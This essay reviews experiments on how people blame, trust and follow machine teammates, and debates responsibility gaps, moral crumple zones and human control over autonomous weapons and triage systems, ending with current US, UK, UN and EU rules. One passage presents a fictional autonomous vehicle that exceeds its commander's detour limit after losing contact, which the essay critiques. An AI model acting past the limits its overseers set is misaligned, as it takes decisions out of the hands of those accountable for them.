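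People don't always want machines to save the greater number. In a 2023 paper on rescue dilemmas, Jukka Sundvall and colleagues described accidents in which a rescuer could save either one innocent victim or two people who had caused the accident. People judged a robot more favourably when it saved the innocent victim. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, people preferred the robot to save two. Judgements of humans and robots differed most for decisions that broke a norm.

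Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, also in 2023, asked participants to judge a nurse whom a doctor had ordered to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants were less accepting when a robot nurse obeyed than when a human nurse did, and they preferred both to respect the patient's refusal. In end-of-life care, people tend to approve less of an AI doctor than of a human one for withdrawing life support, but not for continuing it.

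How harshly people seem to judge machines can depend on what researchers ask them. Gall and Stanton contrast two studies of road accidents. In one, participants held an autonomous car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe crash. In the other, they judged a crash caused by automation more harshly and thought its victims deserved more compensation. The first result may not show leniency towards machines, because participants in that study also blamed the car's makers and the government more than they blamed the human driver. A questionnaire about the car alone would not measure the blame people put on its makers.

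People do not consistently judge machines more harshly than humans. They tend to be harsher on a robot that forces treatment on a patient or stands by while several people die, and more lenient on a machine that calls off an attack. Kox and colleagues cite Hidalgo and colleagues' proposal that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. This explanation fits the trolley study, but not the case of the robot that saved one innocent person instead of two guilty ones. It also doesn't fit the experiment by Kox and colleagues, in which participants forgave a robot for a mistake but resented it for a choice that had the same result.

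Most participants in these studies judged a stranger in a story. Gall and Stanton instead had people work with an artificial teammate and blame it for shared failures. Their 31 participants, recruited through Facebook, guided simulated aircraft past enemy fire in 24 trials of up to 40 seconds. The teammate suggested routes and had either a human or a machine-like face, with one, two or three stars showing whether it ranked below, level with or above the participant.

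On a scale from 1 to 7, participants blamed high-ranking teammates with human faces 0.62 points more than low-ranking ones (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 1.15). In difficult missions, this difference was 0.92 points, and participants blamed low-ranking teammates with human faces 0.73 points less than low-ranking ones with machine faces. The odds of participants accepting a recommendation were about 1.6 times as high for low-ranking teammates as for high-ranking ones.

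The results on rank are shaky. When Gall and Stanton asked participants whether each teammate had been a leader or a follower, the number of stars made no significant difference to the answers, so participants may hardly have seen the stars as a sign of rank. The measure of trust is also rough. Participants accepted only about a fifth of the recommendations, and the researchers counted ignoring one or taking manual control as a lack of trust, though a busy player might do either without distrusting the teammate.

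The failures in this game also showed incompetence rather than unethical behavior. But the experiment is still relevant to standards because all six teammates had the same error rates, with 10% false positives and 10% false negatives. Differences in how often they were wrong therefore can't explain why participants blamed some more than others. A commander who relied on soldiers' complaints to decide which robot to withdraw might choose one because of its face, even if it made no more errors than the others.

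### When people follow the machine

The experiments on trust suggest that people recoil from an unethical machine. Under other conditions, they may go along with it, which is more dangerous because then nobody objects.

*Robots in the moral loop* describes a study of 62 US military cadets who worked with an adviser for three months during a course. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The adviser helped them gather intelligence and check targets in a command exercise. Afterwards the cadets faced an imaginary wartime dilemma. Their five options ranged from saving all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers to doing the reverse. They first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing civilians, and they chose again.

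After this advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, and so did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

Almost half of a group of future officers reconsidered how many civilians to sacrifice after a short recommendation, whoever gave it. That is worrying, but every cadet received advice, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. They also all heard the recommendations in the same order, and some may have guessed that the researchers wanted to see answers change. Good officers also change their minds after hearing a reason, so doing so isn't a fault in itself.

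The three-month course is still a great improvement on a twelve-minute game, because it gave the cadets time to get used to their adviser. It also points to a weakness in relying on human teammates to check a machine's ethics. Suppose a targeting program recommends strikes with gradually higher civilian casualties, and gives a plausible reason each time. An officer who would have refused the worst of these strikes on his first day may accept it after a year. His trust in the program may never fall, in which case a survey of trust would not detect the problem.

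In other circumstances, people do seem to consider a machine's ethics before following its advice. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a training scenario for drone operators in which participants were more willing to accept advice from an AI that followed ethical principles than from one that disregarded them. The results may differ because a machine that openly ignores a principle puts people on guard, whereas the cadets' adviser offered a respectable one, saving as many lives as possible.

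Language models could make a machine's bad advice more persuasive, but people may also resent it more. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants played a prisoner's dilemma with artificial partners. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. When asked about betrayal, 83.3% morally condemned a partner based on a language model more strongly than one that followed fixed rules. In addition, 86.7% were more likely to use rewards and punishments with the language-model partner. The researchers connected participants' reasons for condemning it more strongly with its natural language, which encourages people to see it as human.

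These percentages fit a sample of only about 30 people, and the game is very different from a rescue. The comparison is also between two machines, so it can't show whether people would condemn a human traitor more or less than a language model. But it suggests that results from older experiments, in which the machine said little, may underestimate how angry people will be with a teammate that chats to them and then lets them down.

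Evidence from hospitals is thin. Kargarnovin and colleagues review a simulation of pandemic triage in which teams worked with an AI. They reported more engagement, more control and closer agreement with the guidelines when the AI advised and a person decided, or when people chose which cases to hand over, than when the AI had full control. Full automation made the collaboration less believable and reduced the moral pressure people felt.

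Kargarnovin and colleagues interpret the lower moral pressure as a sign that people had disengaged from the ethical stakes rather than as relief from work. If so, a hospital that hands triage to a program shouldn't expect nurses to notice when the program treats a group of patients unfairly. The simulation did not test this directly, since it varied how much authority the AI had, not whether it behaved well. To test it, researchers could hide a systematic error in the program's rankings and record how long staff take to object at each level of AI authority.

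### From reactions to standards

Experiments can show whether teams work better with ethical machines, but they haven't yet. Kargarnovin and colleagues discuss only five studies in the part of their review about ethics. People in these experiments usually know that nobody will die, and a researcher often controls the supposed machine. Many participants are students or volunteers, and a student may not react to a simulated explosion the way a soldier who has seen real ones would. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran the same simulated house search with a civilian group and a military group. More researchers should copy that design to check whether civilians' reactions predict soldiers'.

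A better test would follow real crews through months of exercises, with hidden dummies standing in for casualties. Some crews could work with a robot that stops for the dummies, and others with an otherwise identical one that drives past them. Researchers could record how often the crews checked, overrode or left behind each robot, and could count missed casualties in the team's score. If crews found the second robot so disturbing that they stopped using it, a service would have a strong practical reason to avoid it, even if it cared only about efficiency.

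Even if the crews had liked the callous robot because it brought their supplies sooner, it would still have abandoned the man on the landing. He isn't on the team, so questionnaires about the team's trust don't include him. Ethical standards mostly protect people in his position, such as civilians, prisoners and patients. An army would not drop its ban on shooting prisoners because some platoons were happier without it. Teammates' reactions likewise can't settle whether a machine should meet ethical standards.

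Surveying the general public has a similar limit. People in Sundvall's studies favoured the innocent, but a rescue service that programmed its robots to do the same would make them breach the profession's duty to treat people according to need. The public may be right and the profession wrong, but that needs an argument, which a survey of preferences doesn't provide.

Surveys also can't decide whether machines deserve blame. People get angry with printers too.

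Teammates' reactions matter to how an organization introduces a standard and to what it owes its staff. The distress of a soldier whose robot has killed a child is a harm, whether or not he was at fault. Some stricter standards for machines may also be easier to defend if crews would otherwise refuse to work with the machines. But an organization has to find out why people object before it changes the machine. A hospital should correct a triage program that nurses distrust because it misjudges patients with dark skin. If they distrust it because it refuses to put an injured colleague ahead of sicker strangers, the hospital should explain the ranking and keep it.

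## Who answers when a mixed team does wrong

A crew may be angry with a robot that drove past a bleeding man, but the man's family will want an explanation from a person. They could ask the engineers who built the robot or the commander who sent it up the stairs. Some philosophers think that if a machine is autonomous enough, it may be unfair to hold any of these people responsible for what it did, a problem they call a responsibility gap.

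### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows that they are surrendering and kills them anyway, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding prisoners or to avenge other robots. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly stand trial for the robot's attack:

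1. An army may use a weapon only if people can normally hold someone fairly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Programmers are not responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sends the weapon is not responsible for its choices either.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow gives two reasons for the first premise. First, if we kill people and nobody accepts responsibility, we treat them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. Second, courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them, so wars would become more brutal. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines have the same fault.

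He agrees that programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander seems a better candidate, since we already hold officers responsible when their artillery shells land off target. Sparrow thinks this is the right approach to weapons that are merely unpredictable, including the ones that existed in 2007. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them, and he may be punished for decisions he didn't control.

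Sparrow considers punishing the machine by docking its pay, locking it up or destroying it. These would count as punishment only if the machine suffered and if we would feel that we had wronged it should it turn out to be innocent. But destroying such a machine would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes this as the objection that there is "no appropriate subject of punishment".

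Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but don't understand them well enough to deserve punishment. An army could declare the commander responsible, but that would be unfair to him, and not doing so would be unfair to the victims.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow and others, argues that it is incoherent to describe a machine as making genuine decisions without being responsible for them. The example of child soldiers seems to answer this objection, since a ten-year-old with a rifle really does decide whom to shoot, and few people would hold him fully responsible.

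A more serious problem for Sparrow's argument is that it applies to few current machines. A drone that misidentifies an airliner as a bomber hasn't chosen to kill passengers. It is unpredictable in the way artillery is, so on Sparrow's own account the commander can be responsible. Language-model agents are closer to the autonomous bomber Sparrow imagines, since they can respond to reasons that nobody individually programmed into them.

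Sparrow also doesn't think that requiring a person to approve every attack will solve the problem for long. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the radio link, and a country whose weapons don't wait for approval will have an advantage. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer that marks each aircraft on his display as friend or foe. If the marking is wrong, it isn't obvious that he is responsible for the resulting death. A pilot who authorises a drone wingman to fire at a target it has identified is in the same position.

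### Responsibility for delegating

A common reply to Sparrow is that somebody always chose to delegate. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that a chain of human decisions leads to the deployment of any autonomous weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Schieman, who calls Sparrow's responsibility gap "alleged", grants that people will be responsible in an obvious sense for what lethal robots do if we let them loose.

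But a person can be part of the chain that led to a death without being at fault for it. Suppose an officer sends a drone that has harmed nobody in 30,000 realistic test flights on the kind of mission it was designed for, and it kills a farmer. The officer is responsible for taking a small risk, which he may be able to justify, but he isn't responsible for the death in the way he would be if he had aimed at the farmer himself. Still, a good human wingman could also have made an honest mistake, and there might be nobody to blame then either. Sparrow allows for such accidents, so an occasional case like this doesn't establish the kind of gap he objects to.

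His comparison with child soldiers also supports the other side. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of conscripting children under 15 and using them in combat. The court didn't have to show that he controlled what each child did, because using them was itself the crime. Lawmakers could likewise make it an offence to send a weapon whose behaviour the sender had no good grounds to predict. The sender would then answer for that offence, even if nobody was guilty of murder.

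It is harder to say which person delegated. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that divides the path from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself into 24 stages. Different people make decisions at each stage with different information. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI.

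Devitt (2022), who studies human-AI teams in the military, draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between three kinds of civilian harm. Some harm is accidental. Some is systemic, resulting from an army's rules, training and procedures. Some is foreseen by the army and accepted as proportionate. Crawford thinks armies too often treat systemic harm as accidental, or blame it on a few bad soldiers.

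Her distinction fits machines well because testers measure their errors in advance. If an air force knows that a drone misidentifies one target in 1,000 and uses it against 5,000 targets, it can expect about five misidentifications. It can't predict which five, and the pilot on each mission may have done nothing wrong. But the officials who accepted the error rate should have to defend that decision for all five. Tracing responsibility back to those who delegated is therefore more convincing for a pattern of harm than for a single death, and it often leads to officials rather than pilots.

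### Answering without being at fault

Another reply is that a commander can be answerable even if he did nothing wrong. US Navy regulations make a captain's responsibility for his ship absolute. On 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan at night, and seven sailors died. The captain, Bryce Benson, was asleep in his cabin, and the officers on watch had not called him. The Navy removed him from command that August and later brought criminal charges, which it dropped in 2019.

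The Navy also criticised how Benson had led and prepared his crew, so the case is an imperfect example of answering without fault. But it shows that losing a command is different from going to prison. Sparrow worries mainly about unfair punishment. A commander can investigate what happened, face the families and give up his post without anyone calling him a criminal, and he accepted these burdens when he took the job.

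Holding a commander responsible for harm that wasn't his fault is fair only if his job also gives him the means to reduce the risk. A ship's captain can train the watch, write its standing orders and replace an officer he doesn't trust. A squadron commander whose drones received new software overnight may be unable to inspect, change or refuse it. If he must answer for the drones anyway, he bears the risk of somebody else's product. The official who approved the software had more influence over that risk, so that official should also be held responsible, even when not at fault.

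Human crews can also leave gaps in accountability. According to an account Devitt cites, the US military punished 12 of the 16 people involved in the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz. Those punished included a general, the gunship's crew and the special forces team on the ground. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible for the deaths, but never received an answer.

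### Accepting the gap

Someone could also agree with Sparrow that there is a gap but think it worth accepting. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 20 civilians in a campaign, and a court could fairly blame somebody for 8 of those deaths. Machines would wrongly kill 10, and nobody would be to blame for any of them. If an army sent soldiers to avoid the gap, 10 more civilians would die so that somebody could be blamed for 8 of the deaths.

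Sparrow could appeal to respect for the victims, but this argument, like the one from dignity, has the uncomfortable result that more people die. His other reason for the first premise is a better answer. If nobody risks punishment, commanders may send machines more often and into more crowded places. With three times as many missions, the machines in this example would kill 30 people. An army that defends a responsibility gap by pointing to the lives the machines save should therefore count deaths over the whole campaign, and somebody should have the power to withdraw the machines if the total rises.

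Victims can still receive compensation and an explanation when nobody can be blamed for the harm. The United States compensates people injured by certain vaccines from a special fund, without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. An army could do the same for the families of people its drones wrongly kill, and tell them what went wrong. Compensation wouldn't fully satisfy some families, who would still want someone put on trial.

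### Moral crumple zones

People who want to avoid a gap in responsibility can end up blaming whoever was nearest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, this person protects the system and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame.

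Devitt's main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018 when one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit her. The software kept changing its classification of her. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, but had switched to "other" by 1.5 seconds before. It planned to steer around her, then calculated that it couldn't. It alerted the test driver 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before.

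The driver had been looking at her phone. Devitt accepts that she could have prevented the death if she had been watching the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had made her inattention more likely. The year before, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, so nobody else was there to share the watching or notice when the driver looked away. It had also made the safety system less sensitive because it considered the alerts distracting. Researchers have known since studies of wartime radar operators that people are bad at watching for rare events over long periods.

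Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Devitt overstates this outcome in writing that a judge found the driver solely liable. Still, the driver was the only person to face criminal punishment, despite having the least power over the car's design.

A person may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system's failure, even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose a pilot has four seconds to approve each target that his drones propose, and he approves a strike on a bus. The log will record his approval, and an inquiry can hold him responsible without considering whether four seconds was enough. In experiments, people also blamed a teammate more or less because of its face, which is another reason not to assign blame based on first impressions.

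### Finding the weak points beforehand

Devitt calls someone in the pilot's position a "cooked apple", a decent and capable person whose organisation has put them where they can't make a responsible decision. She distinguishes cooked apples from "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions in war. Cooked apples may suffer because others blame them unfairly, or because they blame themselves for more than they could have prevented.

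Devitt proposes a way to find such positions before anyone dies in them. Under her approach, a person is morally responsible only if they are free to decide, know what is going on, and can act on their decision. Researchers can already test how well operators understand a situation. To cover the other conditions, she extends the critical decision method, an interview technique in which an operator goes back over a difficult decision step by step.

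The interviewer asks the operator when he felt responsible, free to use his own judgement and able to make the decision, when he did not, and what produced each feeling. For instance, a drone pilot might say he felt responsible while setting the search area, but not once targets appeared faster than he could examine them. Designers could then make the targets appear more slowly, or the air force could stop having him approve targets and hold the officers who set the limits responsible for the results.

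Devitt also adapts a workplace safety scorecard from New South Wales, Australia. The scorecard highlights risks that an interview about a single decision may miss, such as a manager dropping safety measures because a new system has run for six months without an incident.

The questions are sensible and easy to ask, but Devitt proposes them without trial results. They also measure how responsible people feel, and an operator who trusts a machine too much may feel in control. Testers should therefore compare the answers with what operators do. For example, they could plant a school bus among the proposed targets during an exercise. If most pilots approved it and later described themselves as free, informed and capable, the air force would have found a problem that interviews alone would miss.

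### Leaving every moral decision to people

Van Diggelen and colleagues interpret meaningful human control as a design rule that people should make all the moral decisions in a team. This would prevent the gap in responsibility from arising. They add that people need enough time and information for their decisions to count. If a car suddenly hands control to its driver in the middle of an emergency, the driver could be blamed for a crash they had no real chance to prevent.

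A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person has already made. A guided torpedo does this, because somebody chose the target ship before launching it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound is a harder case. An uncrewed vessel ordered to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat is harder still, because so much depends on what it counts as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that there is no sharp boundary, and that experts would have to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

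They recommend combining two kinds of control. Prior control means settling a moral question before the situation arises, when there is time to think. Real-time control means settling it on the spot, when more facts are available. In their example, Taliban fighters shoot at American soldiers from the roof of a block of flats that may have families inside. The soldiers could shell the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. A commander could forbid shelling inhabited buildings before the mission, but only somebody at the scene could judge whether this building was inhabited.

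The main weakness of the rule is that it defines a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, which van Diggelen and colleagues say include safety and privacy. They treat moving around as a task that a machine can do without making moral decisions. But when a robot is carrying fluids to a trapped woman, a slower route may kill her, and almost every choice the robot makes affects somebody's safety. Taken literally, the rule would require a person to drive the robot. It works better as a requirement that people settle in advance the important trade-offs they can foresee.

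### Control over triage under time pressure

Experiments can test whether people have the control that such a rule assigns to them. In the simulated triage task by van der Waa and colleagues, healthcare professionals worked with an agent that explained its reasoning. They were under time pressure and had too few resources to follow every medical guideline.

The professionals felt in control of the team's moral choices when they could quickly see the consequences. When the consequences appeared much later, they felt less in control and less responsible. They hardly used the agent's explanations during the task, perhaps because they were short of time or trusted the agent too much, but afterwards they described them as useful.

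This is discouraging for prior control, because a doctor who sets a program's priorities in the morning may not see how they affect patients until the evening. But the findings are about how much control people felt they had. *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, a 2023 study by Birgit van der Stigchel and colleagues, comes closer to testing actual control. Participants triaged patients in a simulated pandemic with an agent that gave either sound or biased advice. The results suggested that participants may not have had enough control to correct the bias. The study was exploratory, so it is weak evidence about how experienced staff would perform in a real hospital.

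People under time pressure therefore sometimes felt in control, but neither experiment gives much reason to believe they would have caught the agent's mistakes. If a hospital's only safeguard against a biased program is a nurse who has twenty seconds per patient to overrule it, it would be wrong to treat her as the decision-maker. The hospital should give her more time or audit the program's rankings itself, and its managers should answer for what the audit misses.

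### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think meaningful human control requires too much supervision. If a person must always be able to watch and intervene, an army loses much of the benefit of autonomy, and an enemy who jams the radio link can paralyse its machines. They instead propose "meaningful human command", based on mission command, a military tradition in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

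In their fictional example, a soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences prevent a helicopter from reaching him. The commander sends him to a field hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers a fast but exposed route, a partly covered one and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a forced detour adds more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

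To raise less dust, the vehicle decides on its own to slow down, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this to the commander, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when he later hears about it, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

On an hour's journey, the limit would be 3 minutes and the detour 4.2 minutes, so most people would forgive the vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the kind of initiative a commander would want from a human subordinate. But the commander approved it only after the vehicle had started, when his approval made little difference. If the detour had led into an ambush, he would have had to answer for a risk he hadn't known about. Van Diggelen and colleagues would presumably object that the vehicle had made a moral decision,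 because it weighed the soldier's need for surgery against the danger of discovery.

Devitt's earlier proposal for "advanced control directives", which Hepworth and colleagues also describe, would deal with this better. These directives are modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak. The commander could have told the vehicle that if it lost contact, it could take any covered detour of up to 10% as long as the soldier's condition was stable. The vehicle would have behaved the same way, but the commander would have made the decision and could be asked to defend it.

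Hepworth and colleagues want to ensure accountability at the level of the military unit, through its training, norms and chain of command. This is better than blaming whoever operated the console, because a unit can compensate victims and change its procedures. But an institution can discipline many people and still leave the victims without an explanation, as the unanswered question about Kunduz shows. The army should also name an officer for each mission who must explain to victims what went wrong.

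### What the rules require

In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is the defence department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023. It defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Under the directive, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

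The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The Air Force has promised that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon from its new drones, which is stricter than the directive. The Air Force could presumably relax that promise and still comply with the directive, as long as it passed the necessary reviews.

In February 2026 the department and Anthropic began a dispute over who sets such limits. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, so its refusal can be a safeguard. But a company's terms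 of use are a poor substitute for law, because a competitor may offer looser ones.

Britain's defence ministry published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in 2024. It puts into practice the ministry's ethical principles for AI, which require clear human responsibility for a system's outcomes and defined ways for people to control it throughout its life. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers to oversee responsible AI, so someone has a duty to ask about responsibility and control before a system enters service.

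Such duties apply only to systems that meet the relevant definition of autonomy. Lundgren and Wood note that British military doctrine from 2017 counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". By this standard, Britain could deny having any autonomous weapons. The American definition is broad enough to cover missile interceptors and landmines.

On 4 September 2026, an expert group at the United Nations adopted by consensus a report that sets out elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chair presented the report at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the elements require control and human judgement to ensure that such weapons comply with the law, and include measures on responsibility and accountability.

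In an earlier draft, the December 2025 *Rolling Text*, the expert group CCW GGE LAWS (2025) told states not to make or acquire lethal autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed a statement in the March draft that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), connected the draft's requirements for predictability and traceability with the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Traceability matters for responsibility because an inquiry needs records to find out who decided what.

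Governments disagree about how much the agreed report commits them to. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey insists that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

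In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published before the review conference in November, Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews reports that governments gave the expert group two years but no such mandate, though the group may recommend whether the result should be binding. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) also blamed the United States.

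No treaty currently deals specifically with responsibility for autonomous weapons. The ordinary law of war still applies, and its duties fall on states and individuals. A commander who knowingly sends a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded town can already be guilty of a crime. The law provides much less basis for holding anyone responsible when everyone took reasonable care and the drone still killed civilians.

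The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, but it covers some of the work of hospitals and rescue services. Systems count as high-risk if they assess emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage emergency patients. A robot that searches a collapsed building doesn't fit this description, though it might count as high-risk for other reasons.

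Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Until then, patients must rely on other protections, such as medical device rules and negligence law.

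The AI Act places duties on the maker and the hospital as well as the nurse, which makes it harder to blame her for failures she had little control over. It also requires effective oversight, which is more than having a person click "approve". But a hospital could give its nurses an override button and a training course on automation bias and still leave them twenty seconds per patient. Regulators should ask the hospital for evidence that nurses catch planted errors at their normal working speed.
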